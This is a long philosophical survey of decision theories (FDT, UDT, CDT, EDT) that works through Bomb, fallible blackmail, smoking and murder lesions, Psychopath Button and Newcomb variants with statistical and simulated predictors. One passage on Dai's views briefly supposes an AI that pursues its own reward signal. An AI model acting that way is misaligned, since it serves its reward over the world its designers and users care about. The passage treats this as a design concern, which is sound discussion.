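A commenter pointed out to Dai that even a selfish person would want to commit herself to Left in advance, but they agreed that this gives her no reason to take Left if she never made the commitment. A reader of Bentham's Bulldog's essay described a simpler case with the same pattern. Someone copies you and asks one of the copies to choose between one scoop of ice cream for himself and two for the other copy. Before the copying, when you might become either copy, you want the one who chooses to pick the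 two scoops for the other. Afterwards, if you are the one choosing and you are selfish, you take the one scoop for yourself.

Dai's interlocutor suggested that a selfish agent who has failed to commit herself could still adopt UDT after seeing the bomb. She would define a utility function that counts only copies who failed to commit and then saw a bomb, and UDT would then recommend taking Right. Dai agreed that this might work, but answered that it would change her values, making her selfish in a different and perhaps alien way. She might want to think for a long time before making such a change, and until then UDT would still be incompatible with her values. People also probably can't make a commitment like this binding without future technology for modifying themselves.

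The interlocutor also proposed a general method for turning selfish values into ones that UDT can use. The agent rates how good each history would be if she were the first copy, then if she were the second, and so on, and adds up the ratings. In simple cases like Bomb, a selfish agent who doesn't yet know which copy she will be would want to commit to UDT with this total as her utility function. The interlocutor admitted that the method becomes confusing in messier worlds, where the utility function may not distinguish two agents even though they are about to make different decisions.

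*Notes on "Can you control the past"* (2022) offers a different reply: if several physical systems run your algorithm, there is no further fact about which of them is really you, so the selfish agent has no such fact to care about. It compares this to a quantum coin that you have tossed but not yet looked at, where one future version of you will see heads and another will see tails. This undermines the idea that the agent in Bomb is secretly one of the two. But it doesn't obviously rule out her preferring not to be burned, since only one of the two would burn, and preferences need not rest on deep facts about identity.

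The appeal to simulation is also a limited defence of Left, because a critic can suppose that the predictor studied the agent's brain without simulating her. In the comments on *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"*, one reader said that "assume you're simulated" was the only argument for taking the bomb they had ever been able to follow. A supporter of FDT replied that this assumption gives people a useful intuition but doesn't settle what to do if you really are in the situation, and that FDT's supporters need to answer that question. They can appeal to the prior instead, but then their defence no longer depends on uncertainty about being simulated.

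Dai thinks the problem matters more for humans than for AI design. Humans plausibly have selfish values of this kind, among others, so a decision theory for humans should accommodate them. Dai sees no sense in giving an AI such values, and therefore considers UDT acceptable for AIs in this respect. Another commenter observed that an AI that pursues its own reward signal would resemble the selfish agent more than an AI that cares about the state of the world would. Dai's more favorable verdict about AI therefore assumes that designers avoid building AIs that pursue their own reward signals.

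### How accurate a blackmailer must be

In Schwarz's blackmail case, the blackmailer predicts what the victim would do if she received his demand. If she receives none, she has nothing to decide, so her only policies are paying and refusing. The case therefore doesn't have Bomb's ambiguity. Which policy FDT recommends again depends on how accurate the blackmailer is and on the stakes.

Suppose paying costs the victim 1 unit of utility, refusing costs her 9 because her secret comes out, and she loses nothing if she never receives a demand. The blackmailer predicts correctly with probability p and makes his demand only if he predicts that she will pay. If her policy is to pay, she receives a demand with probability p and loses p × 1 on average. If her policy is to refuse, she receives one only when he errs, and loses (1 − p) × 9. Refusing is the better policy if

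9(1 − p) < p, which means p > 0.9.

If the prediction is 80 percent accurate, her expected loss is 1.8 under a policy of refusing and 0.8 under a policy of paying, so FDT recommends paying. At 90 percent, both policies have an expected loss of 0.9. At 99 percent, the expected loss is 0.09 for refusing and 0.99 for paying, so FDT recommends refusing. If she loses c by paying and r by being exposed, refusing is better when the accuracy p is above r / (r + c). The threshold is therefore very close to certainty when the victim could avoid ruin by paying $1.

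The calculation assumes that the blackmailer is equally accurate about both kinds of victim. If he isn't, and the losses stay the same, refusing is better whenever people who would refuse receive demands less than one ninth as often as people who would pay. Suppose he threatens half of those who would pay and 4 percent of those who would refuse. Those who would refuse then lose 0.36 on average, and those who would pay lose 0.5, even though he misses half of the people who would pay.

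None of this answers Schwarz's objection, which needs only one case where FDT tells the victim to refuse a fallible blackmailer. If a defender makes the blackmailer inaccurate enough that FDT recommends paying, the two sides agree, but about a different case. At 99 percent accuracy, FDT still recommends refusing, even though a victim who has already received the demand loses 9 by refusing and only 1 by paying.

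## Lesion cases in which a condition influences the choice itself

In a lesion case, a physical or psychological condition influences both what the agent does and how things turn out for her, and nobody predicts her choice. Her act is evidence that she has the condition but can't cause it. FDT seems well suited to such cases, since a lesion neither runs her decision procedure nor models it. But descriptions of these cases rarely explain how the condition influences the choice, and FDT's recommendation can depend on the explanation.

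### Lesions that affect desires and lesions that affect reasoning

In the usual smoking lesion problem, the lesion makes people love smoking. Neal contrasts this with a lesion that affects which decision rule people use. In Neal's story, everybody wants to smoke but wants much more to avoid cancer. Everybody knows that smokers get cancer more often, and that smoking isn't the cause, because a randomized trial found no difference in cancer rates between people assigned to smoke and people assigned to abstain. Interviews show that smokers and non-smokers have the same beliefs and desires. The only remaining explanation is that a common cause, such as a lesion, produces cancer and also inclines people towards a decision rule that favors smoking, such as CDT.

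The philosophers Arif Ahmed and Ellery Eells both dismissed this possibility. Ahmed argues that a lesion that made people smoke would do so even in people who had never heard that smoking was a symptom of anything. CDT and EDT agree about what those people should do, so the lesion can't work by making people favor one theory over the other. Neal replies that we can suppose everybody has heard. Eells argues that a lesion can't affect which rule a rational person uses, because her rationality already determines the rule. Neal answers that this holds only if nobody makes mistakes about decision theory, and the long dispute over Newcomb's problem shows that careful people keep making them for decades. That seems right whichever side of the dispute is mistaken.

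The tickle defence does not work when the lesion affects reasoning. Everybody has the same craving, so the agent cannot learn from hers whether she has the lesion. Deciding to smoke is therefore new evidence that she has it, and EDT seems to recommend abstaining. Neal adds that a follower of EDT would pay a small sum to be tested for the lesion and then smoke whatever the result, which Neal considers clearly irrational.

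Neal thinks the agent should smoke whether the lesion affects desires or reasoning. If you noticed that people who seem rational to you get cancer more often than people who seem irrational, Neal argues, you would hardly try to avoid cancer by doing something you considered irrational. Neal admits that a smoker can tell a non-smoker "You could have done better" when the lesion affects desires, but that when it affects reasoning, the non-smoker lacks what the smoker regards as clear-headedness and could have done better only through an unusual effort.

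According to Neal, FDT should also recommend smoking in both versions, because only one instance of the agent's decision function matters to her. Other people may run the same function, but whether they smoke is irrelevant to her, and her own output doesn't change the lesion. Choosing an output is then equivalent to choosing an act, so FDT gives the same recommendation as CDT.

Yudkowsky and Soares's model of the usual version supports this. In it, FDT has one output for each of the two sets of preferences the agent might have. The lesion determines which output controls her body but changes neither output. One can treat a lesion that affects reasoning in the same way, by supposing that it determines whether she runs FDT or some other rule. If FDT is among the rules the lesion promotes, learning that she follows it is bad news. But she can learn that she follows FDT before she decides, and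 abstaining wouldn't make it untrue.

Yudkowsky and Soares also use a test that works for both versions. If a follower of CDT is offered the chance to bind herself not to smoke before any cancer has spread, she will refuse, because this wouldn't improve her chance of survival. But she would gladly bind herself to one-box before a predictor examined her. The lesion and the predictor must therefore differ in some way that matters to her decision.

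Neal's version also avoids two of their complaints about the usual problem. The agent knows what she wants, and the population contains followers of different decision theories, so the correlation between smoking and cancer doesn't disappear. This version is therefore better than the usual one for comparing decision theories.

### Murder Lesion

The smoker enjoys smoking whether or not she has the lesion. In Murder Lesion, the condition also determines whether the act will succeed. Joyce (2012) presents it as one of several cases that Andy Egan offered as counterexamples to CDT, and Levinstein and Soares discuss it in *Cheating Death in Damascus*.

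An agent has a gun aimed at Alfred, a despot, and cares only about whether shooting would make life better for her fellow citizens. She is a random member of a population in which 20 percent of people have a brain lesion that strengthens their nerve but makes their hands tremble when they shoot. Of those with the lesion, 80 percent shoot, and they always miss. Of the rest, only 10 percent shoot, and they always hit. A miss angers Alfred and is worth −30, a hit is worth 10, and not shooting is worth 0. In a population of 1,000 this gives:

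| | Shoot | Do not shoot | Payoff from shooting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 people with the lesion | 160 | 40 | −30 |
| 800 people without the lesion | 80 | 720 | 10 |

A follower of EDT doesn't shoot. Of the 240 people who shoot, 160 have the lesion, so the probability that she has it, given that she shoots, is two thirds. The expected value of shooting is then (2/3) × (−30) + (1/3) × 10, or about −16.7.

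CDT's answer is unstable. If the agent starts with a 20 percent probability that she has the lesion, shooting is worth 0.2 × (−30) + 0.8 × 10 = 2, so she leans towards shooting. But as she becomes more confident that she will shoot, the probability that she has the lesion rises towards two thirds, and shooting looks terrible. If she becomes confident that she won't shoot, the probability falls to 40 in 760, or about 5 percent, and shooting looks good again.

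Joyce argues in *Regret and instability in causal decision theory* that CDT handles such cases correctly, and that Egan went wrong by making agents choose before they had processed all the available information about what their acts would cause. On this account, the agent keeps revising her beliefs until neither act looks better. If c is her probability of having the lesion, this happens when

−30c + 10(1 − c) = 0, which gives c = 0.25.

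Levinstein and Soares conclude that followers of CDT will shoot with 25 percent probability however strong the correlation is. But 25 percent is the agent's probability of having the lesion, not her probability of shooting. Let s be the probability that she shoots. To find it, one averages the probability of having the lesion given each act:

(2/3)s + (1/19)(1 − s) = 1/4, which gives s = 9/28, or about 32 percent.

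The two probabilities do coincide if almost everyone who shoots has the lesion and almost no one else does. The authors then imagine such a correlation, and calculate that followers of CDT would average 0.25 × (−30) = −7.5. With the frequencies in the original case, an agent who shoots 32 percent of the time averages about −5.4, which is still worse than never shooting, so the slip doesn't undermine their criticism. But the criticism assumes that the agent picks an act at random, with probabilities that match her beliefs. They report Joyce's view that an agent who has reached this state may choose either act. *Causal Decision Theory and Decision Instability* also denies that Murder Lesion is a counterexample to CDT, and defends the theory with what it calls the Simple Response.

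### What a lesion can influence

One might work out what FDT recommends by taking CDT's causal graph and replacing the agent's act with the output of FDT(P, G). An arrow would run from the lesion to the agent's choice, as in Sjölander's diagram of the smoking lesion, and FDT would then give the same unstable answer as CDT. This would be awkward for Levinstein and Soares, who attribute CDT's failures to its neglect of subjunctive dependence.

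They reject this graph because a lesion can't change the output of a fixed function. So if people with the lesion shoot more often, something other than that output must sometimes control what they do, and the case doesn't specify what. Someone who follows CDT may not notice the gap, because she believes she can intervene directly on her act. But a follower of FDT needs to know how often her procedure's output controls what she does, and whether it does so less or more often in people with the lesion.

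A brain lesion can affect how someone reasons by changing the inputs to her decision procedure, making her run a different procedure, or making her run FDT badly. It doesn't change what FDT returns for a given input. This is a correct reply to a critic who objects that lesions can affect reasoning, but it makes FDT harder to apply to humans, whose brains don't compute any function perfectly.

### A specification on which FDT recommends shooting

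Levinstein and Soares suggest filling the gap by supposing that everyone has one of two algorithms. With probability y, the shooting algorithm makes a person shoot and the abstaining algorithm makes a person abstain, whatever FDT recommends. With probability 1 − y, both algorithms follow FDT's recommendation. People with the lesion have the shooting algorithm with probability x and the abstaining one with probability 1 − x. For people without the lesion, these probabilities are reversed.

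FDT's output matters only when an algorithm follows it, which has probability 1 − y. Since this probability is the same for everyone, 20 percent of the people whom FDT controls have the lesion, as in the whole population. If the output is "abstain", FDT adds nothing to the agent's expected payoff. If the output is "shoot", it adds

(1 − y) × [0.2 × (−30) + 0.8 × 10] = 2 − 2y.

The expected gain from shooting is positive whenever y is less than 1, so FDT recommends shooting. The gain shrinks as y rises because FDT controls the act less often.

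The paper grants that people who shoot may still do worse on average than people who don't, but attributes this to factors outside FDT's control. For an extreme example, let x be 1 and y be 0.99, and suppose that FDT recommends shooting. In a population of 1,000, all 200 people with the lesion shoot, and so do 8 people without it. Those who shoot average about −28.5. But only 10 of them shot because FDT recommended it, 2 with the lesion and 8 without, and these 10 average 2. If FDT had recommended abstaining, the other 198 would have shot anyway.

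That is a good defence of FDT, but CDT and EDT can also use it if the agent can tell that she is actually deciding and that neither algorithm has taken over. Her probability of having the lesion is then 20 percent whichever act she chooses, so CDT and EDT also recommend shooting. For EDT, this is a version of the tickle defence in which the fact that she is deciding replaces the craving. Under FDT, however, the agent doesn't need to know whether she is in control, because she considers only what her output would change, and it changes nothing when something else determines her act.

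### Whether the specification fits the frequencies

In the original case, 80 percent of people with the lesion shoot, and 10 percent of the others do. One can check whether any x and y reproduce these figures. Suppose first that everyone has one of the two algorithms and that FDT recommends abstaining. People then shoot only when the shooting algorithm takes over, so

xy = 0.8 and (1 − x)y = 0.1.

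Adding these gives y = 0.9, so x = 8/9. These values give the right frequencies, but shooting would then gain the agent 2 − 1.8 = 0.2, so FDT doesn't recommend abstaining.

If FDT recommends shooting instead, the 10 percent of each group whom it controls will shoot as well, so the rates become 90 percent for people with the lesion and 20 percent for everybody else. No other values of x and y give the original rates of 80 and 10 percent. When FDT recommends shooting, the two rates are xy + (1 − y) and (1 − x)y + (1 − y), which add up to 2 − y. Since y is a probability, this sum is at least 1, but the original rates add up to only 0.9. The authors' diagram has this problem. It is a tree of all the ways the algorithms might turn out, and it shows the payoff for shooting wherever FDT is in control. So the tree describes a population whose members shoot when FDT controls them, which can't be the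 population in the original case.

This shows that the example doesn't fit the case it was meant to fill in, but not that FDT gives the wrong answer. The frequencies might describe a population in which hardly anyone follows FDT. If the others abstain when neither algorithm takes over, the values 8/9 and 0.9 give the right rates, and one follower of FDT who shoots barely changes them. But then the agent is no longer a typical member of the population, although the case describes her as a random one.

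The table gives two ways to keep a population of FDT followers while dropping the assumption that the two algorithms mirror each other. Both produce shooting rates of exactly 80 and 10 percent, but FDT recommends shooting in one and abstaining in the other.

| | People with the lesion | People without the lesion | FDT recommends |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDT controls both groups equally often | 70% shoot automatically, 20% abstain automatically, 10% follow FDT | 90% abstain automatically, 10% follow FDT | Shooting |
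| FDT controls people with the lesion more often | 80% shoot automatically, 20% follow FDT | 10% shoot automatically, 80% abstain automatically, 10% follow FDT | Abstaining |

In the first row, a fifth of the people who follow FDT have the lesion, so shooting is worth 2 to them on average. In the second row, a third have it, so shooting is worth (1/3) × (−30) + (2/3) × 10, or about −3.3. FDT recommends shooting only if fewer than a quarter of the people whose choices it controls have the lesion. The original case gives the proportion of people with the lesion in the whole population and among those who shoot, but not among those whose decision procedure controls what they do. Levinstein and Soares therefore have good reason to call the case underspecified. They also warn that the correct answer may differ if the details are filled in another way, though they know of no version that creates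 a problem for FDT.

### Psychopath Button

Psychopath Button, another of Egan's cases, has a similar structure. The agent can press a button that kills all psychopaths. She thinks the world would be much better without them, but she is quite confident that only a psychopath would press the button, and she would far rather live in a world with psychopaths than die.

CDT treats whether she is a psychopath as a fact that her choice can't change. Ahmed claims that standard CDT recommends pressing the button. Schwarz answers that a rational follower of CDT would become undecided about what to do and unsure whether she was a psychopath. Levinstein and Soares, who apply Joyce's approach, think she would end up confident that she won't press the button, though she might still leave a small chance of pressing it. They consider this close to the right answer.

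They apply FDT very differently here than in Murder Lesion, drawing an arrow from the output of the agent's decision procedure to whether she is a psychopath. In their view, a psychopath is just someone who would act in certain ways in certain circumstances, and the agent's decision procedure determines how she would act. Even if everybody is born either a psychopath or not, and no act can change this, whether she is one still depends subjunctively on what she decides. An agent who follows FDT reasons that if she pressed the button, she would be a psychopath, so she doesn't press it.

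If the lesion were treated in the same way, FDT would imply that the agent should not shoot Alfred, since her output "shoot" would make it likely that she had the lesion. In a footnote, the paper also allows the opposite change, in which psychopathy might bypass a person's reasoning and partly control her acts directly, as the lesion does in the paper's model of Murder Lesion. She would then be equally likely to be a psychopath whether her procedure's output was "press" or "don't press".

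The footnote's model doesn't necessarily reverse the recommendation. Suppose dying would be 1,000 times as bad for the agent as a world without psychopaths would be good. In that model, FDT then tells her to press the button only if fewer than about one in a thousand of the people whose reasoning controls their acts are psychopaths. If psychopaths are more common than that, FDT tells her not to press it in either model. But in the main model, how common they are makes no difference, because pressing the button would settle that she was a psychopath.

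The wording of the case is consistent with each of these models. In *What would you say about the following decision problem*, an online discussion of the case, one participant suggests stipulating that nearly everyone wants all psychopaths dead but only psychopaths would press the button. The agent's wish to press it is then no evidence about whether she is a psychopath. But pressing it might be an effect of psychopathy or part of what it is to be a psychopath, and FDT treats these two possibilities differently.

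### Whether the case determines the model

A critic may suspect that Levinstein and Soares choose whichever model gives the answer they like. They can reply that only one of the two conditions depends on the patient's decision procedure. A lesion is damaged tissue, which a surgeon could find without knowing anything about how the patient makes decisions. The tissue would be the same if her procedure had a different output. A disposition to act in certain ways depends on her procedure, because the procedure is part of what gives her the disposition. On this account, the arrows in each model follow from what the conditions are, so one can draw them before working out what FDT recommends.

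The reply is convincing for the lesion, but less so for psychopathy. If doctors identify psychopaths by a brain abnormality that makes people callous, that abnormality is as independent of the agent's choice as the lesion is, and the footnote's model is the natural one. Even if psychopathy is a set of dispositions, it presumably involves many situations, so what the agent would do with one very unusual button might not settle whether she is a psychopath. Levinstein and Soares say only that their main model is the "most natural and illustrative" of several options.

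The suspicion is also hard to dispel because FDT has no accepted method for checking the arrows in its graphs. In Neal's story, researchers could find out whether smoking causes cancer by making randomly chosen people smoke. A similar trial is impossible for subjunctive dependence, since nobody can give a fixed function a different output and see what else changes. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that there is no established way to infer such dependence from observation and experiment, and call this "perhaps the largest open problem" in the study of FDT. Until somebody solves it, a defender who draws the graph must rely partly on judgment, and may be influenced by knowing which graph gives the more attractive answer.

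A critic can avoid the dispute by supplying the missing details. She could stipulate that the lesion shows up on a brain scan, and that people's decisions are sometimes overridden, by the lesion in those who have it and by something else, equally often, in those who don't. FDT then clearly recommends shooting, even though two thirds of the people who shoot have the lesion and miss. Someone who still thinks that the agent shouldn't shoot has a genuine counterexample. But it is much less intuitive, because most of those who miss never decided to shoot, and among people who did decide to, four out of five hit Alfred.

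## Whether the prediction depends on the choice

In Newcomb's problem, FDT recommends one-boxing only if the prediction depends on the output of the agent's decision procedure. But MacAskill gives several examples of how a predictor may be able to forecast her choice without modelling how she decides. Scots might tend to one-box and the English to two-box, and the predictor might know only which she is. He might know how she chose in the past. Or he might have painted the transparent box green because he knows that green is her favourite colour and that she will struggle not to pick it up. Any accuracy noticeably better than chance is enough to create a Newcomb problem.

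MacAskill thinks FDT would treat most of these predictions as mere statistical correlations and so recommend two-boxing in the vast majority of Newcomb problems. That would be awkward, because the intuition for one-boxing was supposed to motivate the theory. A defender could reply that the predictions depend on the agent's choice in some looser sense, but that reply is open to MacAskill's complaint that the theory is a promissory note.

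### Nationality, eye colour and an appointment book

Several readers of MacAskill's essay replied that two-boxing is correct when the predictor bases his prediction on nationality. If he fills the box for every Scot and for nobody English, an Englishwoman who knows this cannot get the million whatever she does. A follower of EDT would also two-box, since no English one-boxer finds the money. The case separates the theories only if the agent does not know what her nationality implies, so that her choice is still evidence about the prediction.

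Demski accepts that FDT may recommend two-boxing even then. He distinguishes evidential Newcomb problems, where the agent's choice is evidence about the prediction, from functional ones, where the prediction depends on her decision function. The transparent-box problem is functional but not evidential, because she can already see the money. Prediction by nationality may be evidential but not functional, and Demski sees no clear reason to one-box there. MacAskill anticipated this answer and objected that the case for one-boxing never seemed to depend on whether the predictor used a simulation or some other method. This is true of the popular argument that one-boxers end up rich, but less true of the argument by Yudkowsky and Soares, who compare the predictor's model of the agent to a twin who computes the same function.

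Demski also describes how a prediction from nationality might depend slightly on the agent's procedure. Suppose 10 percent of Scots grew up with a certain fairy tale, which is connected with why a Scottish agent two-boxes. If she one-boxed instead, those 10 percent might one-box too. If the predictor fills the box for Scots whenever most Scots one-box, and 45 percent currently do, the extra 10 percent would create a majority. If only 30 percent do, the box would stay empty. Demski admits that the effect may be too small to matter. It is also unclear why there would be any effect unless the fairy tale gave its readers the same decision procedure, rather than just similar inclinations, as a lesion would.

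Levinstein and Soares say an agent should two-box if the predictor relies only on eye colour. But they hold that an entry in an appointment book does depend on the agent's decision procedure in a case called Death in Damascus. Death tells an agent in Damascus that he is coming for her tomorrow. She can stay or pay $1 to flee to Aleppo, and she will die if they are in the same city. Death chose his destination yesterday by predicting hers, and he is never wrong. A follower of FDT stays, because Death would be waiting for her in either city and staying saves $1. Levinstein and Soares add that Death may know nothing about how she thinks and may just look up her location in the book. They still hold that the book lists Damascus because her procedure's output is "stay".

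Whether the entry in Death's book depends on her procedure matters more in a variant by Ahmed, in which fleeing is free and she can pay $1 for a coin whose result Death cannot predict. She values her life at $1,000. If the entry depends on her procedure, choosing either city is worth nothing to her, while the coin gives her an even chance of survival and is worth $499 after subtracting its price. But if she treats the entry as fixed, as a follower of CDT does, at least one city gives her an even chance or better, worth at least $500, so she shouldn't buy the coin. Levinstein and Soares think she obviously should buy it.

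The eye-colour predictor is wrong about blue-eyed people who decide to take one box, whereas Death's book is right about everyone, including people who make unusual decisions. Reliability alone can't explain the difference, since the eye-colour predictor is right about 99 percent of blue-eyed people. Levinstein and Soares suggest something similar in a footnote, saying that an agent can partly infer such dependencies from her conditional probabilities. Once she knows that her eyes are blue, the probability that the prediction is "two boxes" is the same whichever act she chooses. But nothing she could learn about herself, short of her actual decision, would make the book's entry independent of where she goes.

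However, this can only be part of the test, because EDT relies on the same probabilities. In XOR Blackmail, paying is excellent evidence that there are no termites, but an agent following FDT ignores it. So FDT also needs an explanation of why the choice and the prediction are correlated. Levinstein and Soares assert one for the appointment book, but they don't describe how the book was compiled.

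Sjölander's diagram of Newcomb's problem offers a more principled distinction for predictors who examine the agent. It separates background factors, such as her age, sex and education, from factors that her decision theory may influence, such as her eye movements, body language and neural activity. If she followed a different theory, a predictor who uses only the background factors would still make the same prediction, but one who also uses her neural activity might not. Vaniver's comment on MacAskill's essay draws much the same distinction between features that the agent can control by deciding to one-box and features that she can't. This separates nationality and eye colour from a brain scan without any impossible suppositions. But the arrow in Sjölander's diagram from the agent's theory to factors such as neural activity represents the ordinary causal influence of the theory she already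 had when the predictor examined her. It doesn't show that a prediction depends on the output of a function that nobody has yet run.

MacAskill's example of a predictor who knows the agent's past choices is harder to classify. If the agent has followed FDT for years, those choices are earlier outputs of the same procedure. To decide whether the prediction depends on the agent's present output, we then have to ask whether that procedure could have answered differently today without having answered differently before.

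### Sudden jumps

MacAskill also argues that any line between predictions and mere correlations will have implausible consequences. Imagine a physical condition S, like the lesion in the smoking case, that makes people inclined to one-box and also causes money to appear in the opaque box. Nobody predicts anything, so FDT recommends two-boxing. Now suppose instead that the money appears because another agent looks at S, sees that it will make somebody one-box, and puts the money in. MacAskill presumes that FDT's defenders will now want to recommend one-boxing, since someone is making a prediction. He finds it arbitrary that the presence of a prediction should matter so much.

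Many cases are possible in between. The agent who looks at S might only partly understand what he is doing, or not understand it at all. Or S could become gradually more complicated until it resembles a predictor. Somewhere in such a series, a tiny physical change would have to switch FDT's recommendation from taking two boxes to taking one.

Vaniver doubts that FDT recommends one-boxing when another agent reads S. In the simplest graph, S still influences the decision and doesn't depend on it, like the lesion. Adding someone who reads S changes nothing, because he would read the same thing whatever the deciding agent's procedure recommended. This seems right, and it answers MacAskill's first comparison. His series of cases in which S gradually becomes a predictor remains unanswered, since by the end S may be modelling how the deciding agent reasons.

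Demski replies that every theory of expected utility has thresholds. If one act is worth 0.999 and another is worth 1, a very small change can reverse the recommendation. The same thing happens to a follower of CDT when a coin decides which of two causal structures she will face and someone slightly adjusts the coin. In a model of Newcomb's problem from *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026), the transparent box holds $1, and the best strategy likewise switches from two-boxing to one-boxing when the predictor's accuracy passes 0.55.

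These comparisons overlook that at an ordinary threshold the two acts are equally good, so it hardly matters which side the agent is on. In MacAskill's series, it matters a great deal if dependence is all or nothing. With a predictor who is right 99 percent of the time, one-boxing is worth $979,000 more than two-boxing if the prediction depends on the agent's procedure, and $1,000 less if it doesn't. A tiny change in S would therefore change the difference in value between her options by $980,000.

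FDT's defenders can smooth out this jump by letting the agent be unsure whether the prediction depends on her procedure. In their footnotes, Levinstein and Soares already allow for an agent who doesn't know which graph is correct and who weights each graph by its probability. Let d be her probability that the prediction depends on her procedure. One-boxing then gains her, on average,

d × $980,000 − $1,000.

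As S comes to look more like a predictor, d can rise gradually, and the two acts are equally good when d reaches about one in a thousand. This also weakens MacAskill's claim that followers of FDT would two-box in most Newcomb problems. At the usual stakes, a follower of FDT should two-box only if she is about 99.9 percent sure that the prediction doesn't depend on her procedure. But MacAskill can suppose that she knows every physical detail of S. She would then be uncertain only about what FDT means by dependence, and it would be strange for the rational choice to depend on that.

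### Predicting from categories

Neal shows that someone could stage a Newcomb problem today with a predictor who uses only statistics. The predictor sorts people into categories by traits such as education, height and brain volume, and finds out how often people in each category one-box. In one of Neal's examples, 80 percent of people are in a category where 5 percent one-box, and 20 percent are in a category where 55 percent do. If the predictor always forecasts the more common choice in each category, he is right about 73 percent of the one-boxers and 89 percent of the two-boxers. He can be right about 77 percent of each group if he randomizes some of his predictions for the larger category.

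Collecting the statistics would take some deceit, because the people in the sample must believe they face a predictor who is already accurate. A 1992 experiment by Shafir and Tversky, which Neal discusses, is a partial precedent. The experimenters told 40 people that a program had predicted their choice from their earlier answers, and 65 percent took one box. The program didn't exist, but the experimenters found afterwards that a simple rule based on those answers would have been right about 70 percent of the time. Neal points out that this figure is probably too high, since they chose the rule using the same answers.

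As with nationality, EDT and CDT disagree only if the agent doesn't know what her category implies. If the categories depend on something like brain volume, she may not know which one she is in. In Neal's example, choosing one box raises the probability that she is in the smaller category from 20 to 73 percent, and the probability that the predictor foresaw her choice is 77 percent. By EDT, one-boxing is worth $770,000 and two-boxing $231,000. A follower of CDT takes both boxes. A follower of FDT seems to do the same, because her brain volume would be the same whatever her procedure's output was.

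Neal defends two-boxing with the example of a town settled by Norwegians and Italians, where a predictor correctly predicts 80 percent of the townspeople and nobody knows how. The predictor might use church membership, library loans, restaurant orders or bowling scores. Neal argues that if the agent learned exactly how such things were connected with her choice and other people's, she would see that she should take both boxes. Since this is true of every possible explanation, Neal concludes, she should take both without knowing which is correct. Ahmed rejects this kind of argument. The agent's act is a symptom of what is in the box before she has the information but not afterwards, so Ahmed sees nothing wrong with choosing differently in the two situations. A follower of FDT can agree with Neal as long as none of the possible explanations involves her decision procedure. If the predictor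 might have run a copy of it, she can no longer agree that two-boxing is best on every explanation.

Neal also describes an impersonal Newcomb problem, in which the predictor makes the same prediction for everyone. He samples the population and puts $1,000,000 in every participant's opaque box if most people would one-box, and nothing in anyone's if most would two-box. Participants know that the share of one-boxers is either 80 percent or 20 percent, but not which. Suppose an agent considers the two equally likely and thinks of herself as typical. If she takes one box, the probability that most people would do the same is

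(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8.

A follower of EDT therefore one-boxes. But within any one population, either everybody gets the million or nobody does, so the two-boxers leave with $1,000 more than the one-boxers.

These cases put FDT's defenders in a dilemma. If FDT recommends two-boxing, it gives the same answer as CDT in the Newcomb problems that people could face with present technology, so its defenders can't claim that it succeeds there where CDT fails. If it recommends one-boxing, the agent has to suppose that many strangers would also have chosen differently if her procedure's output had been different.

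The second option isn't always far-fetched. If many people in the population follow FDT and have the same information, they share a procedure, and its output affects what the predictor finds in his sample. Suppose 20 percent of people one-box and all followers of FDT two-box. If more than 30 percent of the population followed FDT, their switching to one-boxing would create a majority of one-boxers and fill everyone's box. FDT would then recommend one-boxing for the same reason that it recommends cooperating with a twin. But few people follow FDT, so in any real population it would recommend two-boxing unless the others were already almost evenly divided.

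Defenders therefore do better to accept two-boxing, as Demski does for some statistical predictors. This is consistent with FDT's rationale, but it leaves far fewer realistic cases in which FDT and CDT disagree about human choices. Computer programs may be different. Neal notes that a predictor could perfectly predict an AI running on an ordinary digital computer by copying it, though Neal doesn't regard this as the standard Newcomb problem and is unsure whether the same choice would be correct.

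### Predicting with a conscious simulation

Neal thinks a predictor could reach an accuracy of, say, 99.99 percent only by simulating people's thoughts in detail. A person's decision may depend on whether a certain memory comes to mind or whether her pencil breaks during a calculation, and no statistics would capture that. On a functionalist view, which holds that having a mind depends on how a system works and not on what it is made of, such a simulation would be conscious. A person making the choice then can't tell whether she is the real participant or the simulated one.

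This changes what CDT recommends. If the agent is real, taking one box costs her $1,000. If she is the simulation, taking one box causes the predictor to put $1,000,000 in the real person's box. Neal gives each possibility a probability of one half, so one-boxing gains

0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $1,000 = $499,500.

The agent would take one box even if she thought there was only a 1 percent chance that she was the simulation. Neal concludes that CDT gives the correct answer in every version of Newcomb's problem, which is to take two boxes if the predictor relies on statistics and one box if it simulates the agent. If that is right, nobody needs FDT to explain why one-boxing is sometimes rational.

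The conclusion depends on the simulated agent caring about the real one. Neal acknowledges that if she didn't, CDT would still recommend two-boxing, but considers such indifference bizarre and perhaps incoherent. Neal argues that a person's identity changes from minute to minute, so someone who cared only about "me" in this narrow sense would have no reason to care about her own future self either. This argument goes too far, because people commonly care about their own futures in a way that they might not care about a copy's. Dai takes such selfish values seriously enough to count them against UDT.

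The simulation must also be conscious, or at least the agent must be unable to rule out that she is the simulation. Neal grants that if an accurate simulation could lack consciousness, one should treat it like prediction from categories and take both boxes. For a follower of FDT, consciousness makes no difference, because an unconscious model that computes her decision function has the same output as a conscious one. So the two theories still disagree about a predictor that uses an unconscious simulation.

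Statistics and full simulation may not be the only ways to predict a choice. A predictor might understand how somebody reasons about a problem well enough to foresee her conclusion without reproducing every thought. If the agent is a computer program, he might prove what it will output without running it. Neither method creates a simulated person who the agent might be, so CDT recommends two-boxing even though the prediction depends on her reasoning. Neal's argument that near-perfect accuracy requires simulation is plausible for people who are easily distracted, but much less so for people who have firmly made up their minds.

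CDT and FDT also still disagree about the prisoner's dilemma against a psychological twin. A selfish twin who is uncertain which of the two she is has no causal reason to cooperate, because both twins are real and neither decides anything for the other before the other acts. Neal treats the prisoner's dilemma as similar to the impersonal Newcomb problem and thinks that defecting is rational. One of Neal's reasons is that the other player is no better a simulation of this agent than of anyone else of the same type. This fairly describes two ordinary criminals, but not a twin who reasons exactly as the agent does.

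CDT can closely match a good policy when the predictor uses simulations. Suppose the predictor runs three simulations, each of which can randomize independently, and predicts whatever the majority of them choose. An outside observer would want the real person and the simulations each to take one box with a probability of about 99.983 percent, which earns the real person eight cents more on average than always one-boxing. Neal shows that participants who follow CDT settle on the same probability if they expect the others to randomize as they do. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (2024) examines more generally whether CDT can recommend the policy that looked best in advance, if the agent has suitable beliefs about who and where she might be.

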